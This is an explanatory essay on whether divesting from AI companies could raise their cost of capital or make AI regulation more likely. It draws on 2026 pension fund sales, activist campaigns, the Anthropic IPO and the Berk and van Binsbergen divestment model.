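# Divestment from AI companies as a route to regulation, and why its effect is hard to estimate

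## What is divestment from AI companies meant to achieve?

Divestment means selling a company's shares or debt, or refusing to hold them, for moral or political reasons. Churches, universities and pension funds have used it against companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid, against tobacco companies and, since 2012, against producers of coal, oil and gas. Some people who fear advanced AI want investors to divest from the companies that build it. They hope to leave the industry short of money. They also hope that an industry with lower earnings and less public support will find it harder to fight off regulation.

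### What counts as divestment

*Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), a study from Oxford University's Smith School, defines divestment as a "socially motivated activity of private wealth owners". The owner can be an individual saver, a university endowment, a public pension fund or a manager acting for any of them. They can divest from publicly traded shares, stakes in private companies, bonds or loans.

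Divestment is defined partly by its motive. If a fund sells its shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because it thinks the price is too high, it is making a financial decision and may well buy the shares back after a fall. A fund that divests sells because it objects to what the chips are used for, and it stays out even when the price looks attractive. The two sales look the same from the outside, so it is hard to tell from sales records which funds divested.

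A consumer boycott is a refusal to buy a company's products. Cancelling a $20 monthly chatbot subscription reduces the developer's revenue by that amount, while selling the developer's shares doesn't reduce its revenue. People can easily do one without the other. For example, a programmer may own no AI shares and still pay for AI tools because the job requires them.

Engagement is closer to the opposite of divestment. The investor keeps the shares and uses the rights that come with them, including votes at the annual meeting, formal proposals to other shareholders and private talks with management. For example, the American shareholder group SOC Investment Group says on its page *Artificial Intelligence* that it has filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The proposals ask each company to report how much revenue its AI products bring in and how much it would need to earn a competitive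 return on what it has spent. Only shareholders can file such proposals, so an investor who has sold all its shares can no longer file one. Economists call engagement "voice", and call both divestment and boycotts "exit".

Divestment differs from disinvestment, a term Ansar and colleagues use only when a company or person gives up physical assets in an industry or country, sometimes because a law compels it. In the South African case, a university that sold its shares in a manufacturer with a factory there was divesting, while a manufacturer that got rid of the factory was disinvesting. The AI equivalent of disinvestment would be a technology group closing its AI laboratory or selling its data centres. Campaigners often want divestment to lead to disinvestment, which probably explains some of the confusion between the terms.

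### Where the money goes when somebody sells a share

A company raises money in the primary market by selling new shares or bonds to investors. Investors then trade them with each other in the secondary market, and the company receives nothing from these trades.

The stock market debut of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows the difference. In November 2026 it held an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. It raised $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the price given in Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), that is about 980 million shares.

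An investor who bought 100 Anthropic shares in the offering paid $8,300, which went to Anthropic, less the banks' fees. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reported that the share price was $97 by the end of the first day of trading. If the investor had second thoughts about AI and sold at that price, the $9,700 came from another investor. Anthropic gained and lost nothing, and the number of shares stayed the same. But if the investor had refused to buy in the offering, Anthropic would have had to find someone else to take those 100 shares.

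Most people never get to make that second choice, because banks usually place new shares with large institutions. Some did in Anthropic's IPO, because the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Those shares were worth up to $16 billion.

Secondary trading can still affect a company indirectly, through its cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors to raise money. A new project has to beat that return to be worth funding. Suppose a company expects a new data centre to earn 9% a year. It will build the data centre if investors will supply the money for 8%, but not if they insist on 10%. The share price reflects the return investors demand. When the price falls although expected profits have not changed, each dollar invested buys a larger claim on those profits, so raising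 new money becomes more expensive for the company. At $60 a share, Anthropic would have had to issue about 1.36 billion shares to raise the same $81.3 billion, and its existing owners would have kept a smaller part of the business.

Selling shares on moral grounds may not push the price down like that, or keep it down. A neutral investor, who cares only about financial return, will buy those shares if the price is low enough.

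### Which companies an investor might sell

The range of AI-linked companies is wide, and an investor who wants to divest has to decide where to stop.

- Developers train the most advanced models. Anthropic is now one that anybody can buy on a stock exchange.
- Large technology groups own developers or fund them. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Meta has its own laboratory, Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has put billions into Anthropic.
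- Chip makers supply the hardware. Nvidia designs most of the processors that developers use for training, and other companies manufacture them.
- Data-centre builders and operators, such as Oracle, put up the buildings and rent out the computing power. Some of them borrow heavily to do it, so their bonds and loans matter as well as their shares.

AI companies differ in how much they depend on investors. Alphabet earns enough from advertising to pay for a great deal of construction, while a young developer or an indebted data-centre company has to keep raising money from outside. A campaign that aims to restrict funding therefore has reason to target these more dependent companies, even if companies like Alphabet are better known.

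Most savers who own these shares did not choose them. Anyone with a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, owns part of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are among the biggest companies in the index. To divest, they have to leave the fund or find a version that excludes these companies.

### Three different goals

People who call for divestment from AI tend to run together three goals that need different things to go right.

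One aim is to slow AI down by making it harder for AI companies to raise money. If this worked, their cost of capital would rise, and they would then cancel data centres and do smaller training runs. This could happen without any politician noticing, but it would depend heavily on how much money was involved and whether the companies needed it.

Another aim is to change how a particular company behaves. Investors might refuse to invest until a developer publishes its safety tests or drops a military contract. This requires a demand that management could meet. An investor who thinks the company should not exist has nothing to offer it in return for better conduct.

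The last goal is to make regulation more likely. Investors who divest for this reason are trying to influence legislators, so the company's finances matter only to the extent that they affect what legislators are willing to do.

Ansar and colleagues found a similar mixture of aims in the campaign against fossil fuels. Its supporters wanted to keep coal, oil and gas in the ground, to turn energy companies towards cleaner supply, and to push governments into measures such as a carbon tax or a ban on new drilling. The researchers reject as "typical and erroneous" the simple model in which divestment changes companies' conduct by causing them financial hardship. They expect the direct financial effects to be small and see a greater threat in stigmatisation, in which a company or industry comes to be seen as disreputable and others avoid dealing with it. New legislation is among the main consequences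 they expect from stigmatisation.

If the same holds for AI, the political goal is the most realistic of the three. However, the big oil companies of 2013 were old businesses with large cash flows of their own, whereas an AI company has just asked the public for $81.3 billion. The case for a direct financial effect may therefore be somewhat stronger for AI developers than it was for oil companies.

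### What kind of regulation

Advocates of regulation do not all want the same law. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, and groups such as Pause AI that campaign for a halt to the most advanced development. In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported on demands to stop the race after the head of Meta said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, was arriving. One congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn the public before the industry was regulated.

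The milder proposals would make developers test models before release, admit outside auditors, report accidents and pay for harm their systems cause. The stronger ones would require a licence for large training runs, cap the computing power used in them, or forbid the building of superintelligence. A company can stay profitable under a testing rule, but a cap on training threatens the growth its shareholders have paid for, and they would probably fight it much harder. So the pressure divestment would have to exert depends on which of these laws its supporters want.

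### The argument and the replies to it

Some people who say that AI could kill everyone also own shares in AI companies or promote their products. Advocates of divestment often begin by objecting that this is inconsistent. They argue that someone who believes that developing a technology does more harm than good should by default avoid helping it along, much as people who worry about the climate avoid promoting coal. They allow exceptions when helping would have a large benefit.

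Divestment is meant to make regulation easier by making AI companies less profitable and less popular. When the companies are highly profitable and popular, a legislator who proposes limits threatens people's savings, jobs and products that voters use every day, and faces opponents with plenty of money for lobbying. When they are less so, there is less to lose, and the companies themselves may agree to restrictions more readily. Any reduction in profit or popularity helps a little. On this view, divestment supplements lobbying and public campaigning. It also has more effect when a well-known critic of AI does it, because other people notice.

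Sceptics mostly accept that the gradient exists but doubt that divestment moves anything along it. AI is the biggest investment boom of the decade, its data centres account for a good part of American economic growth, and its products have spread extremely fast. By comparison, a $1 million holding was less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading. Some sceptics add that investors leaving fossil fuels could move their money into solar power and batteries, while AI has no such substitute, though advocates dispute this.

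Divestment is unlikely to reduce the danger from AI in proportion to the money withdrawn. Reducing the risk of human extinction by a billionth could be worth a good deal, but an investor who withdraws a billionth of this year's AI funding probably achieves less than that. A company that loses one investor looks for another, and ends up with nearly as much money as before, on very slightly worse terms and after a bit more effort. Legislation is even less likely to follow in proportion, because a bill either passes or fails. The effect of selling may be close to nothing until a great many investors have sold, and then quite large.

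Advocates answer that investment attracts more investment. One person's money encourages the next person to invest, and lenders will lend against both investments, so a withdrawal could reduce a company's funding by more than the amount withdrawn. Whether this happens or other investors fill the gap presumably depends on how they interpret the sale. They hold back if they take it as a warning about the company, but see a bargain if they think the seller acted only on ethical grounds.

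Advocates of divestment can agree with critics that an individual trading existing shares has hardly any direct effect on how much AI companies invest. They can still maintain that selling is useful as a public signal, especially when the seller is a fund that would otherwise have supplied new money. The two sides then disagree about whether the signal reaches lawmakers.

Another reason to sell, which does not depend on any of this, is that people whose savings rise with AI shares may talk themselves out of supporting a pause. Selling removes that temptation, although investors can also reduce it by making sure a crash in AI shares would not ruin them.

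Campaigners use the phrase "theory of impact" for the chain of causes by which an action is supposed to bring about its goal. For divestment as a route to AI regulation, the chain runs like this:

1. Enough investors sell AI-linked shares and debt, or decline to buy new issues, and say publicly why.
2. Their selling raises the companies' cost of capital, or it damages the industry's reputation even though its finances hardly change.
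3. Legislators come to see limits on AI as cheaper or more popular than before, or the companies lose some of their power to resist.
4. A legislature passes a law that it would otherwise have rejected, delayed or weakened.

Divestment can lead to regulation without raising AI companies' cost of capital, if the damage to the industry's reputation is enough by itself to persuade legislators to act.

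## Who is selling AI shares, and for what reasons?

Large pension funds sold billions of dollars' worth of AI-linked shares in 2026, saying the shares had become expensive and took up too much of their portfolios. Some public employees and students want their institutions to sell shares in particular technology companies over war and surveillance, but they have had little success. Hardly anybody is asking investors to sell shares in AI developers on the grounds that advanced AI is dangerous, although this is the kind of divestment that advocates hope will lead to regulation.

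### Funds that sold because of price and concentration

The biggest known seller is CalPERS, which manages about $637 billion for California's public employees. In the first half of 2026 it cut its directly held shares in Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla by 26%. *美国最大养老金撤退！Calpers大幅砍仓“Mag 7”转投私募* (许, 2026), a summary in Chinese, attributes this figure to a Financial Times analysis of regulatory filings. Anton Orlich, the fund's deputy investment chief, told the newspaper that share prices were high and a few companies dominated the market, so CalPERS was spreading the money over hundreds of companies. It was also putting more into private equity, which means stakes in companies not listed on a stock exchange.

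The sale was worth about $14 billion, by a rough estimate. The Equable Institute, a pension research group, calculated that CalPERS still had $65.2 billion in AI-related companies on 30 June, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*. The same seven companies make up 63% of AI-related holdings across the 25 largest American public pension systems. If CalPERS is typical, it had about $56 billion in the seven before the sale and $41 billion after it.

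New York State's $310 billion pension fund sold on a smaller scale. Between April and June it sold about 5% of its Nvidia and Alphabet shares, 4.4% of its Microsoft shares and 3.7% of its Apple shares, according to Chief Investment Officer's *New York State Pension Returns 6.1% in Q1*. The sales were well timed, because technology shares began to slump in July.

The Financial Times found similar caution abroad. Australian Retirement Trust (about $260 billion), Canada's La Caisse ($388 billion) and Britain's People's Pension (about £45 billion) all hold a smaller proportion of American shares than a global index does. 金融界's *全球超级养老金集体减配美股，AI集中度敲响警钟！* (2026), another Chinese summary, adds that the funds worry that a global share portfolio, meant to spread risk over many countries and industries, increasingly depends on a few companies and one investment theme, though the funds do not generally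 reject AI's prospects.

A survey by the research firm Create-Research and the asset manager Amundi covered 167 pension institutions with combined assets of €4.7 trillion. About three-quarters had moved up to 10% of their assets out of the United States, according to 凤凰网's *全球养老金巨头，加速撤离美国资产* (2026). "Up to 10%" could mean 9% or almost nothing, so the total amount moved is unclear. AI was only one of the institutions' reasons, and they were also reacting to the Trump administration's policies and the American budget deficit. Amundi is Europe's largest asset manager and would presumably benefit if more of the money moved to Europe.

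These sales could matter to companies if they lowered share prices, but a legislator wouldn't learn from them that AI is dangerous. Orlich's explanation was that CalPERS wanted a more varied portfolio. Anyone who used the sale to argue for regulation would have to supply a moral reason themselves, and CalPERS could deny that it was the motive.

The sale may not have reduced CalPERS's support for AI developers. Private equity now includes a great deal of AI, and according to 赵's *如何回避AI？*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg article, the analytics firm Markov Processes International found that CalPERS's AI exposure had been rising relative to its peers, mainly through investments in large unlisted companies. A company gets money only when it issues new shares or debt, so a fund can reduce its listed technology holdings while supplying more new money to AI.

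Monte Tarbox, the investment chief of New York City's pension system, turned down a private equity fund because it held too much AI. This withheld new money, so it was closer than selling existing shares to the kind of refusal that might affect a developer's funding. But Tarbox was worried about having to explain losses later, and he raised no moral objection for legislators to consider.

### Campaigns over war and surveillance

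Palantir sells data and AI software to armed forces and government agencies. Campaigners often target it because they have moral objections to its work for the Israeli military and for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Several of their campaigns focus on public pension boards, which open their meetings to the people whose savings they invest.

In Illinois, the Palestinian Community Network has protested at every quarterly meeting of the State Board of Investment for two years. It wants the board, which oversees $29 billion, to drop Palantir, Motorola and other companies it considers war manufacturers. *Illinois pension board hit with protest demanding divestment* (Lamkin, 2026) reports that nearly 100 people came on 28 September 2026. The board let 20 of them in. The protesters had hoped to confront the board's vice-chair, the state treasurer, who did not attend. The organisers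 planned to return on 8 December.

The board that invests Washington State's pensions has more than $73 million in Palantir and over $204 million in the arms maker Lockheed Martin. In Resilience's *Washington State invests my pension in genocide. I’m demanding divestment* (2026), Ross Kirshenbaum, who has a state pension from working as a bus driver, described a September meeting where more than 45 bus drivers, teachers and government workers came to testify. The board let only 45 people speak, a limit it had introduced the year before, after pension members began to demand divestment regularly. Kirshenbaum gave his one minute to a Palestinian colleague whom the limit had excluded.

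Lamkin and Kirshenbaum are activists who support the campaigns they describe, and the boards might give a different account of how they ran the meetings. But neither writer reports that a board agreed to sell anything, and a supporter would surely have mentioned it if one had.

Students at the University of California, Berkeley have done no better. In an April 2026 ballot, about 75% of student voters wanted the foundation that manages the endowment to look into divesting from weapons manufacturers. By June, student leaders had met the chancellor's chief of staff but had had no contact with the foundation's trustees, according to The College Fix's *UC Berkeley has no interest in weapons divestment* (2026).

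The sums in these campaigns are small compared with the sales that funds made for financial reasons. Washington's whole Palantir holding is worth about one two-hundredth of what CalPERS probably sold. But the campaigners say publicly why they want a sale, so politicians can hear their message even when the board does nothing. Because that message is about Gaza and deportations, a politician who wanted to satisfy the campaigners would restrict arms exports or surveillance contracts. A law requiring safety tests for new AI models would do little to satisfy them.

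The military argument could spread to AI developers. Researchers at Empower, working with the Business and Human Rights Centre and two other groups, counted at least 182 pension funds invested in companies developing high-risk AI. The 32 companies they identified include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* warns that armies could use the technology to target or watch civilians. If teachers' unions took this up, they would criticise the same companies that worry people who fear superintelligence, but they would ask for limits on military use. A developer could accept those limits and keep training larger models.

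### Is anybody asking investors to leave because advanced AI is dangerous?

As of early December 2026, no sizeable campaign appears to be asking investors to sell shares in AI developers on the grounds that advanced AI could escape human control or kill people. Individuals make the argument, but no organisation seems to have built a campaign around it with a list of companies, a pledge for institutions to sign and a count of who has signed. The campaign against fossil fuels had all three. Opponents of nuclear weapons copied its approach in "Don't Bank on the Bomb", which has published reports since 2013 on who makes the weapons and who finances them. According to *Financing Our Final Hour*, a book chapter on investors and global risks, many other global risks had yet to attract a similar campaign.

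Anthropic's stock market debut would have been an obvious occasion to start a divestment campaign. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They mention investors once, among the people they say Anthropic courts with its reputation for safety, but don't ask them to stay out of the offering, sell shares or vote in any particular way. Their only call to action is that "we must reject" what they describe as Anthropic's attempt to amass power, and anyone who agrees can add a signature.

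The signers must have known about divestment. They include Bill McKibben and Phil Aroneanu, two of the founders of 350.org, which led the campaign against fossil fuel shares, and Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics who has studied whether investors do more good by selling shares or by voting them. A likelier reason they didn't call for divestment is the breadth of their coalition. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it includes Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading figure in a movement that wants AI to develop faster. Verdon can agree that Anthropic's safety branding is misleading, but he would be unlikely to sign a call to cut off funding for AI companies.

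Some supporters did connect the danger with the share sale, as the headline *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) shows. An investor could reasonably have taken this as a reason not to buy. Even so, the offering broke records, and the shares rose 17% on their first day. They might have risen further without the statement, but there is no way to tell.

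On the day of Anthropic's IPO, around a hundred people protested outside its San Francisco offices against its race towards more powerful models (Digital Journal, *'We don’t want to die'*, 2026). In New York, a coalition of climate, housing and socialist groups gathered outside the Nasdaq exchange, where police arrested at least four people who tried to block the front door (Wilkins, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, 2026).

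The New York protesters often talked about investors, but mainly as possible victims. Planet Over Profit's invitation to the protest, *STOP THE TECH OLIGARCHS*, warned that Anthropic's public offering would force retirement funds to invest. The fear was that insiders would sell at a high price and leave pension savers with the losses. James Inniss, an organiser with New York Communities for Change, said that Anthropic posed a threat "pension fund-style", unlike the kind in the Terminator films. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the organisers demanded a freeze on reckless AI development and no government bailout if the bubble burst. A pension trustee who agreed with Inniss would have a reason to avoid Anthropic shares, but it would be the same reason CalPERS gave for selling its technology shares.

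Campaigns that are mainly about the dangers of advanced AI address governments and the companies themselves:

- ControlAI wants a ban on the development of superintelligence, which it presents in ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* as the way to prevent human extinction.
- Ekō, an online campaigning group, is collecting signatures for the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It plans to deliver them to policymakers and company executives, and says in Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) that it hopes to build the largest public campaign on AI in history.
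- PauseAI and a newer group, Pull the Plug, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in early 2026. About 300 people came at the peak, as Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported. The organisers called for a pause in frontier development and for citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI should develop.

These groups may have decided that asking lawmakers for a law is quicker than persuading pension funds first. They are also small. The London march, the biggest AI protest Britain had seen, drew no more people than a large lecture theatre holds. A divestment campaign needs members inside many institutions at once who will go to board meetings for years. The Illinois and Washington campaigns drew on much larger movements that already had such people.

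Consumer boycotts have got further than divestment, at least in having a named campaign, QuitGPT, which urges people to give up ChatGPT. Kenny Moll, an activist affiliated with QuitGPT, spoke at the Nasdaq protest about AI's environmental impact and AI companies' ties to government surveillance, Hendrix reported. There is no reliable public figure for how many people have cancelled a subscription because of the campaign. A count of pledges would not provide one, since some people who sign never had a paid account and others come back. Some who leave ChatGPT also move to a competitor, which reduces OpenAI's revenue but leaves the industry's total about the same.

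### How much of an index fund is AI?

It is hard for investors to leave AI, because AI-linked companies now make up a large part of the stock market. According to 赵, Goldman Sachs estimates that companies building AI infrastructure, including chip makers and the big cloud computing groups, account for about 40% of the value of the S&P 500. Someone with $10,000 in a fund that tracks this index therefore has about $4,000 in these companies.

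The figure depends heavily on how AI companies are defined. It includes the whole value of a company like Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. Counting only companies that train advanced models would give a smaller share, while adding power suppliers and every company that uses AI would give a much larger one. When the pension fund for Los Angeles County's employees tried to measure its own exposure, it could only narrow its estimate to between 8% and 19% of its holdings.

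Equable estimates that the 25 largest American public pension systems have $578 billion to $707 billion invested in AI. Colorado's fund has the highest share, at 18.7% of its assets. These figures leave out corporate debt and don't fully cover private equity. Much of the money is invested this way because the funds track indexes that weight companies by market value. When Nvidia's price rises faster than the market, a tracking fund ends up with a larger proportion of its money in Nvidia without buying more shares.

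Investors can remain exposed to AI even if they move their money into foreign shares or bonds. In the Amundi survey, 29% of pension institutions favoured shifting shares into emerging markets, but three chip makers alone make up more than a quarter of the benchmark index for those markets. Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, found that AI-related borrowing made up nearly half of the bonds that financially sound companies had issued in 2026. A fund that sells its Alphabet shares and buys a general bond fund may therefore end up holding Alphabet's debt, and if the bonds are newly issued, Alphabet receives the money.

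Excluding AI would have been expensive in recent years. A Bloomberg Intelligence index of AI-related shares beat the wider market by about 11 percentage points a year over roughly two years. A fund that had held $100 million in the rest of the market instead of those shares would have ended up more than $20 million behind. That could reverse in a crash, which is what CalPERS is worried about, but a board has to decide whether to divest without knowing if one will come.

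### What trustees may do with other people's money

Individual savers can accept a loss for the sake of their principles, but pension fund trustees are investing other people's money. American law generally gives them fiduciary duties to act in the interest of those people and to invest with care, which includes spreading risk. Members can sue if they think trustees have sacrificed returns to a cause. Trustees of a university endowment have similar duties to the institution and its charitable purposes.

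Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff, two law professors who oppose university divestment, accept that it may be legal under narrow conditions. Their case against it in *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment* (2026) is mostly practical. They argue that divestment is unlikely to bring the social benefits its supporters want, and that it complicates the management of the endowment and invites lawsuits. They want universities to commit in advance to investing only for risk and return. They also note in *Divesting University Endowments* (2026) that university leaders have largely resisted student demands to divest from Israel by appealing to fiduciary obligation, institutional neutrality, or both. University leaders would probably respond to demands to divest from AI in the same way.

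Supporters of AI divestment could reply that a pension is worth nothing to a teacher who dies in an AI catastrophe, so preventing one is in the members' interest. I think a court would ask how much this particular sale reduced the danger, and a single fund trading existing shares reduces it by almost nothing.

 The trustees would be accepting a possible loss for their members in exchange for a benefit that nobody could measure.

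Trustees also face politicians who oppose divestment. Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists, reports that the Trump administration and officials in Texas, Oklahoma and elsewhere are trying to stop public pension funds from setting investment standards of this kind. In those states, a board that publicly condemned AI companies might provoke a law against divestment before it helped bring about AI regulation.

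The safest course for a board with moral doubts about AI is to sell for financial reasons and say so. Concentration is a respectable reason, and CalPERS and others have already used it. The University of Michigan did something similar in 2021, when it changed its investment policy on fossil fuels to reduce the financial risk from climate change, and it does not count the change as divestment. A university that sold its AI shares for such reasons would have a good defence in court, but legislators would have no reason to see the sale as a judgement on the dangers of AI.

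## Can selling shares make AI development more expensive?

Legislators may care why a fund sold its AI shares, but the effect on the share price depends mostly on how much it sold. CalPERS's sale of roughly $14 billion could have raised the companies' cost of capital about as much as a sale of the same size made in moral protest. Financial economists disagree about how large such effects are. The best-known estimate, from Berk and van Binsbergen's *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), is that ethical investors in the United States were changing companies' cost of capital by less than one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). Other research points to a larger effect.

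Refusing to lend to AI companies or buy their new shares is more likely than selling existing shares to raise the cost of AI development, because the biggest technology groups now spend more on buildings and equipment than their businesses bring in.

### From a sale to a cancelled project

Suppose a share trades at $100 and investors expect it to be worth $110 in a year, a return of 10%. Some shareholders then sell on moral grounds. Neutral investors already own as many of these shares as they want at $100, and buying more would tie more of their savings to one industry, so they will take the extra risk only for a better return. At $99 the expected return is 11.1%, which may be enough.

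The price stops falling once neutral investors have bought all the shares on offer. If that happens at $99, the company's cost of capital rises from 10% to 11.1%, and a data centre that would earn 10.5% is no longer worth building.

Selling shares may not make AI development more expensive, for several reasons. Neutral investors may need a discount of only a few cents to buy the shares. Managers may not react to a small fall in the share price, because companies usually estimate their cost of capital first and then decide separately what return a project must earn. A company with plenty of cash may keep building, although in theory a lower share price should make it more willing to buy back its own shares instead.

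Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner built an early model of the process in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001). In their model, green investors refuse to hold shares in polluting companies, and a polluter pays to clean up if winning those investors back would raise its share price by more than the cleanup costs. Using realistic numbers, they calculated that green investors would need to control at least 20% of the money in the market before any polluter reformed. At the time, green investors controlled at most 10%.

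An AI developer could respond in a similar way if investors wanted it to publish safety tests. But if they want it to stop building advanced AI, it can't win them back without giving up its business, so their refusal to hold its shares can restrain it only by raising its cost of capital.

### Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate

Berk and van Binsbergen, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2025, wanted to know how much the cost of capital rises. They used a standard textbook model in which investors weigh expected return against risk. They compared a market in which all investors are alike with one in which some refuse to hold "dirty" shares, and found that a short formula gives a close approximation of the difference:

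change in cost of capital ≈ M × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

M is the market risk premium, the extra return investors expect from shares compared with safe government debt. Berk and van Binsbergen set it at 6% a year. The other inputs describe the campaign and its target:

- γ (gamma) is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to people who divest. The remaining investors have to absorb what they sell, and γ/(1 − γ) measures how much each remaining dollar must take on. If 2% of the money leaves, the other investors need to hold about 2% more of the dirty shares. If half leaves, they need to hold twice as much as before, and if 80% leaves, five times as much.
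- V is the dirty companies' part of the total value of the stock market. Neutral investors can absorb a small industry more easily than a large one.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the returns of dirty and clean shares. It is 1 if they always move together and 0 if their movements are unrelated. The term 1 − ρ² is the part of the dirty shares' risk that investors can't reproduce with clean shares. If the correlation were perfect, neutral investors would swap one kind for the other with no discount at all.

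Strictly speaking, the result is the change in the gap between the two groups' costs of capital. People who sell dirty shares generally buy clean ones, so capital also becomes slightly cheaper for clean companies.

For their main estimate, Berk and van Binsbergen counted American companies as clean if they belonged to FTSE4Good, a stock index that screens companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds. By this definition, dirty companies made up 27% of the market, and their returns had a correlation of 0.93 with those of clean companies. About 2% of mutual fund money was in ESG funds. These figures give a change of 0.44 basis points.

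| Wealth of investors who divest (γ) | Dirty companies' part of the market (V) | Correlation (ρ) | Change in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |
| 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |
| 82% | 27% | 0.93 | 100 basis points |

The second row counts a company as dirty only if no socially conscious mutual fund held it. The third uses the highest estimate of the number of ethical investors, which comes from the industry that sells ethical funds. The last row comes from solving the formula for a rise of one percentage point.

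An increase of 0.44 basis points in a company's cost of capital is unlikely to stop it from building a data centre. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion. If the company's cost of capital is 8%, the campus has to earn $656 million a year to be worth building. An increase of 0.44 basis points adds about $360,000 to that. The company would cancel the project only if it expected a return between 8% and 8.0044%, and nobody can forecast a data centre's earnings that precisely. Even an increase of 10.6 basis points would add only $8.7 million a year, a little over 1% of what the campus already has to earn.

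Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that divestors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect, but this depends on what counts as significant. In an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk used a rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital as the standard, for which an earlier draft of the paper required 86% of investors. That standard is demanding, since a rise of a quarter of a point might already end some doubtful projects. By the formula, the smaller rise would take a little over half of the market, which no divestment campaign has come close to.

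They also tested the prediction on real prices, using companies that joined or left the FTSE4Good index between 2002 and 2021. Vanguard runs the world's largest social index fund, which tracks this index and so has to buy companies that join and sell those that leave. If ethical investors matter, a company's share price should jump when it joins. Prices rose by 0.24% on average, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Dividing a price change by the share's duration, roughly the average number of years an investor waits for the company's payouts, gives the change in the cost of capital. With a duration of 25 years, 0.24% comes to about one basis point.

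The test's result is consistent with the model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a large campaign. The Vanguard fund held $12 billion in 2021, when the American stock market was worth about $50 trillion. Hardly anyone would expect purchases by a fund that size to change what a company can afford to build.

### How AI changes the inputs

AI-linked companies make up more of the market than the dirty companies do in the main estimate. If V is 40%, which is Goldman Sachs's figure for the AI infrastructure companies in the S&P 500, and everything else stays the same, the result rises from 0.44 to about 0.66 basis points.

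The other two inputs are harder to find. Nobody appears to have counted the investors who refuse to hold AI companies because of the dangers of advanced AI. They probably own far less than 2% of the market, since no sizeable campaign is asking investors to divest for this reason. No published correlation between AI-linked shares and the rest of the market would fit this formula. The correlation may well be lower than 0.93, because news about AI moves many AI-linked shares together, and a lower correlation would make the effect larger.

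Even without a figure for the correlation, the formula sets an upper limit on the effect. Its last term can't be greater than 1, the value it takes when AI shares are uncorrelated with the rest of the market. If investors with 2% of all wealth divested from companies worth 40% of the market, the cost of capital would therefore change by at most about 4.9 basis points, or $4 million a year on the $8.2 billion campus. If investors with only 0.1% of wealth divested, the limit would be a quarter of a basis point.

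The short formula also assumes that dirty shares are about as volatile as the market, but AI shares may be more volatile. If their price swings were one and a half times as large as the market's, the effect would be 2.25 times as large, and the limit for 2% would rise to a still modest 11 basis points.

According to this model, a campaign against a single developer would have even less effect. Neutral investors would have to take on more shares in only one company rather than a whole industry, and they could reduce their other AI holdings to make room. Anthropic's critics might prefer a single target because it makes their public message clearer, but it would also make the sellers easier to replace.

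### Evidence for a larger effect

The model is based on the assumption that neutral investors readily buy shares that become cheap. Some studies of actual returns suggest that they don't, or that they require a much larger discount than the model predicts.

Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk studied American tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies in *The Price of Sin* (2009). Pension funds and other institutions sensitive to public disapproval held fewer shares in these companies than in otherwise similar ones. From 1965 to 2006, the shunned shares returned about 0.26 percentage points a month more than comparable shares, or roughly 3 points a year. If investors demanded all of that extra return because others were refusing to buy, the effect of shunning would be several hundred times what Berk and van Binsbergen calculated.

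Shunning probably didn't cause all of the extra return. Hong and Kacperczyk point out that these companies also faced a greater risk of lawsuits, for which investors would want compensation in any case. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later found in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017) that the extra return disappears after accounting for how profitable the companies were and how cautiously they invested. Tobacco companies are an extreme case in both respects. They are very profitable and have little to build, which is hardly true of AI developers.

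Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) describes a broader 2019 study that also found higher expected returns at companies with poor ESG ratings. A fall of one standard deviation in a company's ESG characteristics was associated with an extra 13 basis points of expected return a month, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. But companies with poor ratings may differ from others in ways unrelated to ethical investors.

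Past returns are an unreliable measure of the cost of capital because they also reflect changes in expected profits. AI-linked shares have recently done much better than the wider market because investors came to expect larger profits, not because they had been shunning the shares.

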